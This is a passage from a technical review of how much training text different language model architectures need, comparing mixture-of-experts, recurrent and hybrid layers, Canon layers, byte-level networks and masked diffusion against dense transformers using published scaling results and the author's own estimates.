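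*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang et al., 2025) compared models that each had about 6.5 billion parameters in total. It measured bits per character, which is closely related to bits per byte, and lower is better. On 130 billion tokens, the dense model scored 0.4594. A sparse model that used 20% of its weights for each token scored 0.4703, and one that used 53% scored 0.4664.

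The 20% model would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the dense model to match it, but would still use 60% less compute. This estimate comes from interpolating between the 20% model's results at 130 and 316 billion tokens, which puts the match at about 240 billion. The same method gives a factor of about 1.6 against a dense model trained on 68 billion tokens. For models with 2 billion total parameters, the factor is about 3.5. None of these factors is in the paper, and each depends on a few single runs.

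A likely reason is that each expert learns only from the tokens routed to it. If a router sends each token to one of eight experts and spreads the tokens evenly, each expert trains on an eighth of the text, whereas a dense model trains all its weights on all of the text.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, turned this tradeoff into a rule of thumb. A sparse model with up to eight experts beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if its training tokens are multiplied by the number of experts. A dense model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 8 billion tokens should therefore lose to a four-expert model of the same total size trained on 32 billion. Ludziejewski and colleagues call the rule conservative. In their test at this size, models with two and four experts beat the dense model at equal compute, using about 1.6 and 2.6 times as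 many tokens, respectively.

### Equal parameters, compute and text

Li and colleagues then compared sparse and dense models with the same total parameters, training compute and unique text. Their sparse model needs less compute per token, so it can process 4.6 times as many tokens on the dense model's compute budget. To keep the unique text the same, they trained it for 4.65 passes over the dense model's 68 billion tokens.

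| Model, about 6.5 billion total parameters | Unique tokens | Processed tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 68 billion | 68 billion | 2.86 × 10^21 | 0.4736 |
| Dense | 130 billion | 130 billion | 5.45 × 10^21 | 0.4594 |
| Sparse, 20% active | 130 billion | 130 billion | 1.17 × 10^21 | 0.4703 |
| Sparse, 20% active | 68 billion | 316 billion | 2.86 × 10^21 | 0.4590 |
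| Sparse, 20% active | 158 billion | 316 billion | 2.87 × 10^21 | 0.4549 |
| Sparse, 20% active | 316 billion | 316 billion | 2.86 × 10^21 | 0.4543 |

With all three resources equal, the sparse model does better than the dense one, 0.4590 to 0.4736. It also matches the dense model in the second row, which had nearly twice the unique text and twice the compute. In this sense, mixture-of-experts does save unique text.

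But the sparse model needs less text because it can make more passes with the same compute, not because it learns more in each pass. A dense model could also make two passes over 68 billion tokens, using about as much compute as the run in the second row. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that up to four passes are almost as useful as new text, so the dense model would probably score close to 0.46 as well. A developer with little text and plenty of compute therefore has less reason to choose the sparse model than the equal-resource result suggests.

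The dense baseline was also rather weak, because it had only 10.5 tokens per parameter, about half the usual compute-optimal ratio. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on models with 3.3 billion parameters, where the dense baseline had 19 tokens per parameter. The sparse model did better again, but by 0.0076 bits per character instead of 0.0146.

Repetition harmed factual knowledge more than the bits-per-character results would indicate. After fine-tuning, the 20% model trained on unique text scored 32.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The one trained on repeated text scored 24.6%, no better than guessing among four answers.

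Li and colleagues found that using about 20% of the weights per token worked best at both 2 and 7 billion total parameters. Other studies find that activating an ever smaller share keeps helping. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Li and colleagues fixed the total, so a smaller active share meant fewer active weights. When the total can grow, adding experts lowers the active share without reducing the number of active weights.

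### Parameters or data?

If extra experts affect only the parameter term of the scaling law, there is a limit to how many tokens they can save, no matter how many experts the model has.

The OLMoE comparison fits this reading. For a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 130 billion tokens, the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper give a parameter term of 0.324 and a data term of 0.317. Removing the parameter term completely would cut the tokens needed for the same loss by a factor of 12, or 17 with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. A dense model with all 6.9 billion parameters active would need 3.7 to 5.0 times fewer tokens. The measured factor of 3 is smaller than either saving, and is what the formula gives if each active parameter counts as 2.5 to 3.6 dense ones. An effect on the parameter term alone could therefore explain the result, though a single pair of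 models can't rule out some effect on the data term.

Adding experts also brings diminishing returns, as this account predicts. In the Switch Transformer experiments, going from the dense model to 16 experts lowered the loss from 1.636 to 1.505. Going from 128 experts to 256 lowered it by only 0.005 more, although the model's total size doubled to 14.7 billion parameters. Past some point, stored weights may be more useful outside the experts, as in DeepSeek's Engram tables.

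The limit applies to how little text a sparse model could need to match a given dense one. There may be no limit to how much more text a dense model would need to match a sparse model with the same number of active parameters. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained a model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters on a trillion tokens. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. According to the Chinchilla formula, a dense model with 0.85 billion parameters could not reach that loss on any amount of text, because its parameter term alone is too large.

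Some scaling studies do give sparse models a different data term. Krajewski and colleagues fitted these two, with D in tokens:

sparse: 30.8 / D^0.147

dense: 26.7 / D^0.127

They conclude that sparse models need longer training to become competitive but then improve faster. With these constants, though, the sparse model's data term is smaller than the dense model's after about 1,300 tokens, so any early disadvantage must come from the parameter term. At 66 billion tokens, the data term is 0.79 for the sparse model and 1.13 for the dense one. The dense model would need about 1.1 trillion tokens, 16 times as many, to reach 0.79.

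If that were right, mixture-of-experts would be one of the largest known improvements in data efficiency, but the fit is weak evidence for the claim. It puts the loss that no model can remove at 0.47, compared with 1.69 in the printed Chinchilla formula and the 1.9 that Gundlach and colleagues used. Text and tokenizers differ, but with a floor this low, the other two terms have to account for much of what is probably unremovable loss, so the division between them means little. Krajewski and colleagues also found that increasing the training text from 16 to 65 billion tokens lowered the loss by almost the same amount however small the experts were. This favours the parameter account, at least for how finely the experts are divided.

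*Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures* (2024) reports a much smaller effect. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, sparse models used data about 16% more efficiently than dense ones at similar compute. If this means that a sparse model learns as much from one token as a dense model does from 1.16, it needs about 14% less text.

In the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the number of experts can change both the parameter term and the data term, including their exponents. As training compute rises from 10^20 to 10^22 operations, the optimal number of tokens grows by a factor of 9.1 for a dense model and 5.5 for one with 32 experts. In a two-term law, these factors imply a data exponent about 1.1 times the parameter exponent for the dense model and 1.7 times with 32 experts. The higher ratio could mean that experts help a model learn faster from text, or that they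 reduce the benefit of adding active parameters. The results of Clark and colleagues point to the second explanation, since experts helped large models less.

### What compute-optimal sparse models want

For a fixed compute budget, sparse models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than dense ones. These are the optimal splits according to Ludziejewski and colleagues:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Dense: parameters / tokens | 32 experts: active parameters / tokens | Tokens per active parameter, dense / sparse |
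|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.7 billion / 9.7 billion | 0.67 billion / 24.9 billion | 6 / 37 |
| 10^21 | 5.7 billion / 29.3 billion | 2.85 billion / 58.4 billion | 5 / 20 |
| 10^22 | 18.8 billion / 88.6 billion | 12.2 billion / 136.9 billion | 5 / 11 |

The optimal number of training tokens for the sparse model is 2.6 times that for the dense one at the smallest compute budget and 1.5 times at the largest. Tian and colleagues also found that sparse models need more text, but in their results the ratio rises with compute. For a model that uses 4 of 64 experts plus one that is always on, their formulas give a ratio of 1.5 at 10^20 operations and 1.8 at 10^22. Nobody has explained the disagreement. The dense models in the table also have an optimum of only about 5 tokens per parameter, far from the usual 20, so the exact numbers probably depend on the training setup.

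A sparse model trains on more tokens than a dense one at the same compute budget, but it may not need more tokens to reach the same loss, because it can reach that loss on a smaller budget. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the Ling series that Tian and colleagues work on, estimates that a sparse model needs about a third of the compute to match a dense model trained with 10^21 operations. Tian's formula gives the dense model 63 billion tokens at that budget and the sparse model 61 billion at a third of it.

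The two models would therefore reach the same loss on almost the same amount of text, with the sparse one using a third of the compute. At 10^24 operations, where the reported advantage is just over 3.5, the sparse model would need roughly 10% more text. This calculation combines two studies whose expert layouts may differ, so a difference of 10% in either direction means little. But the scaling law does predict nearly equal text use when an architecture improves only the use of parameters and its builder minimises compute.

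### The factor of two in histories of progress

Reconstructions of algorithmic progress often credit mixture-of-experts with a twofold gain in compute efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues use this figure in their account of progress from 2012 to 2023, but they took it from the literature because they could not test mixture-of-experts cleanly on their very small models.

Published estimates of the compute saving vary widely. Muennighoff and colleagues report a factor of 3 and list earlier results ranging from 2 to 7. Tian and colleagues predicted a factor of more than 7 at 10^22 operations for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, and their trillion-token comparison confirmed this. Krajewski and colleagues estimate a factor of 20 at 10^20 operations, rising above 40 beyond 10^25. Their estimate relies on the same fitted constants as their data terms and extends far beyond their largest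 model, which had 3.7 billion total parameters.

Much of the variation comes from the number of experts. Models with more experts for the same active parameters gain more, but they also need more memory, which a count of operations doesn't include. Most studies that vary training length find that the gain grows with compute, although their estimates of how fast it grows differ. A constant factor of 2 is therefore probably too low for recent large models.

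A larger compute gain would not imply a larger saving in text. In the trillion-token comparison, the compute gain was more than sevenfold, but the sparse and dense models trained on the same number of tokens.

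## Do recent recurrent and hybrid layers learn more from each token?

Some recent designs reach the same results on less text. In controlled tests at 7 to 8 billion parameters, a hybrid of recurrent layers and attention needed 35% to 49% fewer tokens than a transformer. A transformer with small added connections called Canon layers needed about 28% fewer. Purely recurrent models show no consistent saving. They do well on loss and on tests of stored knowledge, but they are much slower to learn how to look things up in the text they are given. It is also unclear how much the successful designs learn from each token, because slightly more effective parameters could produce similar savings.

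### A memory of fixed size

A linear attention layer calculates the same queries, keys and values as ordinary attention. Instead of keeping every key and value, it adds each new pair to a single matrix S:

S ← αS + v kᵀ

output = S q

The product v kᵀ stores the value v under the key k, and a query similar to k retrieves something close to v. The factor α, between 0 and 1, makes older content fade. S stays the same size however long the text is.

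State-space layers such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, have a similar update but are derived differently. The xLSTM adds LSTM gates to a matrix of this kind. Like the quasi-LSTM in the comparison on books, these layers can process many positions at once during training.

Gated DeltaNet adds a correction step:

S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

The layer reads what S already holds under k and writes only the difference between that and the new value, scaled by β. Suppose nothing fades, β is 1, and the memory holds 5 under some key when the value 7 arrives with the same key. Plain linear attention adds the two and later retrieves 12, while Gated DeltaNet adds only the difference, 2, and later retrieves 7. The variant Kimi Delta Attention has a separate fading rate for each dimension of the key, so it can keep some features while forgetting others (*Linear Attention Architectures*,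 2026).

Developers adopted recurrent and hybrid layers mainly to reduce the computing resources that long contexts require. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that at 32,000 tokens a full attention layer stores 268 million numbers, while their Gated DeltaNet layer stores 0.55 million. That reduces the memory a model uses when it runs, but it is no reason to expect the model to need less training text.

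### Recurrent layers without attention

In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer and two versions of Mamba, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then trained the transformer, Mamba-2 and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion.

| Test | Training tokens | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
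| Average of five common-sense tests | 1.1 trillion | 67.9 | 68.6 | – |
| The same | 3.5 trillion | 68.1 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 1.1 trillion | 46.3 | 29.2 | – |
| The same | 3.5 trillion | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |

On the common-sense tests, Mamba-2 scored higher after 1.1 trillion tokens than the transformer did after 3.5 trillion, which would mean it needed less than a third as much text. But tripling the text raised the transformer's average by only 0.3 points, so even a small lead in score corresponds to a large difference in tokens. The longer runs also used different batch sizes and learning rates. On MMLU, Mamba-2 scored lower than the transformer at both training lengths.

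Much of the MMLU gap came from the question format. In the standard test, the model sees four answers and must give the letter of the correct one. When Waleffe and colleagues measured the probability of each answer's full text, without listing the options, the transformer scored 39.2 and Mamba-2 scored 38.2. Mamba-2 had apparently learned nearly as many facts but needed more training to connect an answer to its letter.

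Training on more text did not fix Mamba-2's weakness in copying. The models read a list of names and phone numbers and then had to give one person's number. The transformer succeeded on lists as long as its 4,096-token context, but Mamba-2, even after 3.5 trillion tokens of training, began to make mistakes on lists longer than about 500 tokens.

The xLSTM's advantage over the transformer is mostly in compute efficiency. *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, based on 672 training runs, reports that the xLSTM reaches a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget tested. At a given budget, the best xLSTM is larger than the best transformer but trains on about the same number of tokens. Its recurrent layers need less computation than attention, so more of the budget can go to extra parameters.

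The xLSTM may also need slightly less text. The compute-optimal models that reach a given loss are about the same size for both architectures, so an xLSTM that reaches it with less compute would also use somewhat fewer tokens. In these fits, the optimal number of tokens grows roughly as compute to the power 0.4, so 20% less compute would mean about 9% fewer tokens. The paper describes the token counts only as similar, so the true difference could be zero.

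### Hybrids

Waleffe's 56-layer hybrid has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feed-forward layers and only 4 attention layers. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests. On MMLU, however, it trailed early in training, caught up at 1.5 trillion tokens and then pulled ahead. If training had stopped at 1 trillion tokens, the hybrid would have seemed to need more text than the transformer to reach the same MMLU score.

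In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined Kimi Delta Attention with full attention in a mixture-of-experts model with 48 billion total parameters, 3 billion of them active. They report that this hybrid beat full attention on every task they tested when both were trained with the same recipe. The matched runs used 1.4 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed the model, reports that it scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. *Kimi Linear* gives scores of 47.2 for full attention and 47.9 for a hybrid with ordinary Gated DeltaNet. Scores at a single token count don't show how many tokens the better model saved. Moonshot has kept the design at much larger scale. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the 93 layers in Moonshot's K3.1 Pro model use Kimi Delta Attention.

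Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, found that their 7.0-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid needed fewer training tokens than Olmo 3, a transformer with 6.8 billion parameters, to reach the same results on two measures. In Olmo 3, three of every four layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet. Over a training run of 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer.

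The two models were closely but not exactly matched. Merrill and colleagues reduced the number of heads from 32 to 30 to keep the sizes similar, and changed a few training settings. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6). It moved ahead on code after mid-training, a later stage on selected text, but the two models' mid-training differed in batch size and in how the text was filtered.

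The hybrid's 35% saving in tokens could come from better use of its parameters, so it doesn't show that the hybrid learned about 50% more from each token. A model with 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens has about 860 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal 20. At that ratio more text barely lowers the loss, so a slight improvement elsewhere can replace a lot of text. By the Chinchilla formula, the hybrid would save 35% of the tokens if each parameter were worth 13% more, using the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, or 26% more, using the printed ones. This calculation is not in the paper, and one pair of models can't show whether the hybrid makes better use of its parameters or of its data.

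### What a Canon layer does

Canon layers reduce the number of training tokens needed by a transformer that keeps all its attention layers. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, with each word a single token. To predict "Potter", the model has to find the first "Harry" and retrieve the token after it. But the vector at the first "Harry" contains no information about "Potter", which comes later. One attention layer therefore has to copy information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter", so that a later layer can find it there.

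A Canon layer does this copying directly, by adding a weighted sum of the current vector and the three before it:

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀h(t) + w₁h(t−1) + w₂h(t−2) + w₃h(t−3)

Each w contains one learned weight for every number in the vector. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, inserted the operation at four places in each transformer layer: before attention, after the calculation of queries, keys and values, before the feed-forward network, and inside it. The four insertions increase the parameter count by only 0.07% to 0.15%. An early implementation slowed training by about 13%, and a newer one by 2% to 3%.

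The idea came from experiments on artificial tasks. An earlier paper in the same series, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2025), reported that small transformers with Canon layers could follow chains of reasoning two to four times as long. But in ordinary pretraining, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit was too small to distinguish from random variation.

### Sixteen transformer runs

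Allen-Zhu trained transformers with and without Canon layers in four settings, using two learning rates for each, to see whether a benefit would appear at larger scale. All 16 runs used Nemotron-CC, a collection of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Each matched pair used the same text in the same order, with the same random seed.

| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU, plain | MMLU, Canon | Token saving |
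|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 45.5 | 46.8 | 36.7% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32.0% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 60.6 | 62.4 | 27.7% |

Allen-Zhu calculated the saving by taking the better result from the two learning rates at each checkpoint and finding when the Canon model first reached the plain model's best final accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter Canon model reached it after about 720 billion tokens.

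MMLU accuracy jumps by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, so a chance jump can make a model first cross the target accuracy too early and exaggerate the saving. At 8 billion parameters, the effect seems small. Smoothing the curve gives a saving of 25.5% to 28.1%, and moving the target by a point in either direction gives 26.5% to 33.9%. The estimate is less certain for the smallest models, whose saving at 1 trillion tokens ranges from 20.6% to 46.0% depending on the target.

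The learning-rate schedule has the opposite effect. When the Canon model caught up, its learning rate was still nearly a fifth of its peak, so a run designed to end at 720 billion tokens would probably have scored higher.

In the 1.3-billion-parameter runs, a Canon model trained for 1 trillion tokens with a complete schedule scored 47.0, while the plain model scored 45.5 after 2 trillion. This suggests a saving of more than half the tokens, compared with the 36.7% from the training curve. However, the 2-trillion-token runs used larger batches rather than more training steps, which probably limited how much the plain model gained from the extra text. Allen-Zhu treats the comparison as illustrative.

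The savings also can't be credited to Canon layers alone, because the Canon models applied rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, while the plain models applied it to all of them.

### Why test scores and loss give different savings

Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than a transformer to reach the same loss and 49% fewer to reach the same MMLU score. If MMLU scores depended only on loss, the two savings would be equal. Unless the difference is due to noise in the MMLU scores, Olmo Hybrid therefore scored better on MMLU than a transformer with the same loss.

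Most tokens in a text have little to do with any one skill, so an architecture can lower its loss by predicting common phrases better without getting better at answering exam questions. It can also get better at exam questions with little change in its loss. Allen-Zhu chose MMLU for this reason, but MMLU is biased toward knowledge stored in the weights and familiarity with multiple-choice questions.

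Allen-Zhu's 48 runs with purely linear models gave very different results depending on the measure. At 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, improved versions of Mamba-2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet all had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text and higher MMLU scores than the plain transformer, so by either measure they needed fewer tokens to match it. Allen-Zhu then gave the models five people's birth years, mixed with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. Both transformers answered correctly more than 97% of the time, but the best linear model did so only 68.2% of the time. For this skill, a linear model would need more training text than a transformer, possibly far more.

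Five names and years would easily fit in a linear model's memory, so Allen-Zhu suspects that the difficulty is learning what to keep. Larger linear models did better, which supports this. This difficulty would also explain why a few attention layers help hybrids so much.

### Greater power or better use of neighbours?

Merrill and colleagues attribute Olmo Hybrid's efficiency to the wider range of calculations it can represent. Transformers have trouble with state tracking, such as following which cup hides a ball through a long series of swaps. Recurrent layers can do this but have trouble recalling exact details. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve some problems related to code execution that neither type of layer can solve alone. They argue that this wider range should also speed up learning on unrelated tasks.

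Allen-Zhu doubts that such power matters much in practice, arguing that what a model can learn matters far more than what it could represent in principle. Without added Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet beat simple gated linear attention at every size. With them, the two had almost identical training losses and average scores within 0.3 points of each other across 13 tests, although Gated DeltaNet still scored one point higher on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. Gated DeltaNet's correction step may therefore mostly help the model use the few preceding tokens.

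Gated DeltaNet layers normally include a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens much as a Canon layer does. If Olmo Hybrid's layers have one, it could partly explain why the model needs less data than Olmo 3. But Allen-Zhu's experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because it compared purely linear models rather than hybrids and used the ordinary form of Gated DeltaNet. Olmo Hybrid doubles β in the correction step so that the memory can reverse the sign of what it holds, and its theoretical advantage depends on this change. Retraining both Olmo models with Canon layers would show how much of the difference in data efficiency remains.

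### A tenfold claim for bytes

*From Tokens to Bytes I*, published in October 2026 by the voice AI company Cartesia, reports a much larger figure. It describes a hierarchical network, or H-Net, that reads raw bytes and learns to group them into larger units instead of using a fixed vocabulary of tokens. In one example, the network first divides a phrase into words and then joins "The end of" into a single chunk.

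Cartesia reports that its H-Net matches SmolLM3, an open transformer with 3 billion parameters, using a tenth of the compute and data. SmolLM3 trained on 11 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025). The H-Net used the equivalent of about 1 trillion. This is not an equal-token comparison, and the two models also differ in size and training text.

In Allen-Zhu's experiments, the plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 62.6 on ten tests after training on 1 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 15 times as many, scored 63.2. Adding Canon layers raised the plain transformer's score to 63.6. Better text and training had already let it nearly match Llama with about one-fifteenth of the tokens and no new architecture, so they could account for much of Cartesia's tenfold saving too.

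### Do the savings shrink with scale?

For transformers with Canon layers, the saving shows no clear trend from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, but with three sizes and this much uncertainty, there could still be one. For gated linear attention, the saving falls from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion. The xLSTM's lead over the transformer may also narrow slowly as compute grows, because the transformer's loss falls slightly faster at each ratio of tokens to parameters that the study tested for both.

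Savings can also shrink when researchers tune the baseline properly. Allen-Zhu cites a study of optimizers in which claimed savings of 29% to 50% fell to at most 9% at 1.2 billion parameters. Small experiments can also hide a real benefit, as they did with Canon layers. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports better test scores than rival architectures at four model sizes, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu found that most differences between carefully tuned architectures were no larger than random variation at that training length.

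The percentage saved also depends on the length of training. If Olmo Hybrid's gain lies entirely in its parameters, the Chinchilla formula predicts that an improvement saving 35% at 6 trillion tokens would save only 11% to 14% at 140 billion, the compute-optimal amount for a model of its size. A saving measured on a small model trained far beyond its compute-optimal amount therefore can't be applied directly to a larger model trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

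## Which architecture learns most when text is fixed and compute is not?

With the usual training settings, masked-diffusion transformers, which learn to fill in hidden words, learn more from a small, fixed amount of text than standard left-to-right transformers. In one study, they needed about a third as much unique text. But the training recipe seems to matter more than the architecture. Stronger weight decay and averaging several models cut the text that standard transformers needed by a factor of 3.75, and in one test a standard transformer with ordinary dropout beat the diffusion model.

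### When parameters cost nothing

In this setting, developers have a fixed amount of unique text, but they can train a model of any size on it for as many passes as they like. This is the strictest test of data efficiency, because saving compute or parameters gives an architecture no advantage. In the Chinchilla formula, two models that can both grow without limit differ only in the data term.

In practice, overfitting sets in first. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained transformers on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, too many passes over the text raised the loss of a model with 300 million parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They expect this situation to become common, because the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%.

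### How fast repeated text loses value

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 study led by Niklas Muennighoff, gave the standard formula for the value of repeated text. If a model makes E passes over U unique tokens, they are worth D′ fresh ones:

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

D′ then replaces D in the scaling law. The constant R determines how slowly repeated text loses value. After R repeats, another pass is worth 37% as much as the same amount of fresh text. In the study, R was about 15 for standard transformers. With that R, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and more passes can never bring the total above 16 times.

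Under this formula, another pass never makes the model worse. Kim and colleagues point out that this contradicts their results, and that the 2023 study left most of its overfitted runs out of the fit. The formula therefore describes repetition well only until overfitting begins.

Repeating only part of the training data can also harm a model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of all training tokens and varied how often each one appeared. The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. In the worst case, the largest model ended with the loss that a run without repeats would have reached with about two thirds of the compute.

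### Learning to fill in hidden words

A standard language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked-diffusion model learns to predict hidden tokens from the visible tokens on both sides. For each passage, the training program picks a random fraction between 0 and 1 and hides about that share of the tokens. To generate text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps.

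Diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so the model gets new prediction tasks from the same text. A ten-token sentence gives a left-to-right model the same ten prediction tasks on every pass, but it can give a diffusion model up to 1,024 patterns of visible and hidden tokens.

Both kinds of model can use the same transformer layers. They differ in the training objective and in whether attention covers later tokens, so switching from one to the other changes the architecture only in a broad sense.

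### Where diffusion overtakes

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 left-to-right models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, with up to 800 passes. On 100 million tokens, the best left-to-right model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The real gap may be larger, because diffusion training gives only an upper bound on the loss.

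Their fits put R at about 31 for left-to-right models and 500 for diffusion models. The table shows what these values imply about repeated text, alongside the 2023 estimate.

| Passes | Left-to-right, R = 15 | Left-to-right, R = 31 | Diffusion, R = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 16 | 31 | 91 |
| Without limit | 16 | 32 | About 500 |

A diffusion model learns much less from its first pass over the data than a left-to-right model does, so these multiples are not token savings. At the model sizes and token counts that are compute-optimal for a single pass, the diffusion model's loss was 10.65, compared with 7.07 for the left-to-right model.

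Diffusion therefore outperforms autoregression only with enough compute. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the compute at which the two perform equally grows as the number of unique tokens to the power 2.174, so doubling the text multiplies it by about 4.5. Their formula gives 4.7 × 10^19 operations for 100 million tokens and 2 × 10^28 for a trillion. The second figure is about 40,000 times what Chinchilla used, but it extrapolates over a 10,000-fold increase in text.

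Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same pattern in larger models. They trained models with a billion parameters on 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, and varied the amount of unique text. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well on test questions as a left-to-right model with 1.5 billion, so it needed a third as much unique text. The diffusion model was still improving when training stopped, so the full saving may be greater. With much more unique text, the left-to-right models stayed ahead throughout training.

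Diffusion models overtook left-to-right models sooner at larger sizes, because larger left-to-right models overfitted faster. Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute as a left-to-right model to reach its best performance. Diffusion models also overfit eventually if the dataset is small enough and the model is large enough.

Validation loss can be misleading here. The left-to-right models often kept improving on test questions after their validation loss had begun to rise. An overfitted model becomes too confident, which raises the loss on both correct and incorrect answers, but the gap between the two losses can still widen.

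### Does regularization close the gap?

Regularization methods, such as dropout and weight decay, discourage a network from memorising its training text. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if training keeps pushing it up. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 in all their runs. This is the usual value, but people chose it for training on fresh text.

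Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested whether stronger regularization would help left-to-right models as much as diffusion did. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on six tests.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 46.8 |
| Left-to-right, with random input tokens hidden | 48.0 |
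| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Left-to-right, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Left-to-right, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3 |

Hiding input tokens was enough to match diffusion while still predicting from left to right. Ordinary dropout did considerably better than either.

The two earlier teams had tried similar methods with less success. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that neither hiding tokens nor attention dropout lowered the validation loss. Ni and colleagues found that hiding tokens and dropout both helped, but not enough to match diffusion. But Gao and colleagues hid a random share of each passage, from none to all of it, while Ni and colleagues used a fixed share within each run. Gao and colleagues also found dropout much more useful in the feed-forward layers than in attention.

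Their setup also favored left-to-right models because it had a smaller network than Ni and colleagues used in their noise tests and three times as much unique text, both of which delay the crossover. They did not test a diffusion model with extra dropout or weight decay, which might have improved it as well.

Prabhudesai and colleagues offer another explanation for diffusion's advantage. They trained left-to-right models on the same text in its normal order and in several shuffled orders. With 16 orders, the loss came close to that of diffusion. The advantage may therefore come from learning to predict tokens in many orders, which a standard transformer can also do.

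### Training one model both ways

In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained a single transformer to predict the next token at every position, either from the earlier tokens alone or from a passage with gaps that it can read in both directions. The finished model can be used as an ordinary left-to-right model without extra computation.

They trained 50 models with 470 million parameters, each on 32 billion tokens including repeats, and varied how often the text repeated. The scores below are averages over nine tests, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

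| Passes | Unique tokens | Left-to-right only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 billion | 26.1 | 26.9 |
| 32 | 1 billion | 22.0 | 23.9 |
| 128 | 0.25 billion | 9.4 | 19.1 |

At 128 passes over the text, the best mixture used 16 of them, an eighth of the training, for left-to-right prediction. Samuel and Charpentier recommend about 16 left-to-right passes whenever the text repeats more than 32 times, with the rest used for filling gaps. They recommend devoting only 1/64 of the training to filling gaps when the text repeats 16 times or fewer.

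A straight line through the last two left-to-right scores, plotted against the logarithm of unique tokens, reaches 19.1 at about 0.73 billion tokens. By this estimate, the left-to-right model would need 2.9 times as much unique text as the mixture to reach that score. The true factor is probably smaller, because the scores climb steeply at first and then level off. These models also used a weight decay of 0.1, so stronger regularization might have helped the left-to-right model here too.

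The method comes from GPT-BERT, which the same two researchers built for the BabyLM competition. BabyLM limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller category, to bring the amount closer to what a child hears. GPT-BERT had the best results among the text-only entries in 2024. However, the organisers found that scores rose strongly with training compute, and the best entries changed their text and training objective as well as their architecture. We therefore can't tell from the ranking how much text any one of these changes saved.

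### Sparse and looped models

Mixture-of-experts models do badly when the text repeats many times. Ni and colleagues trained three left-to-right models for 96 passes over a billion tokens. A dense model with 1 billion parameters did best, and one with 8 billion came second. A mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion total parameters, 1 billion of them active, came last. It has as much room to memorise as the large dense model but does much less computation with each token.

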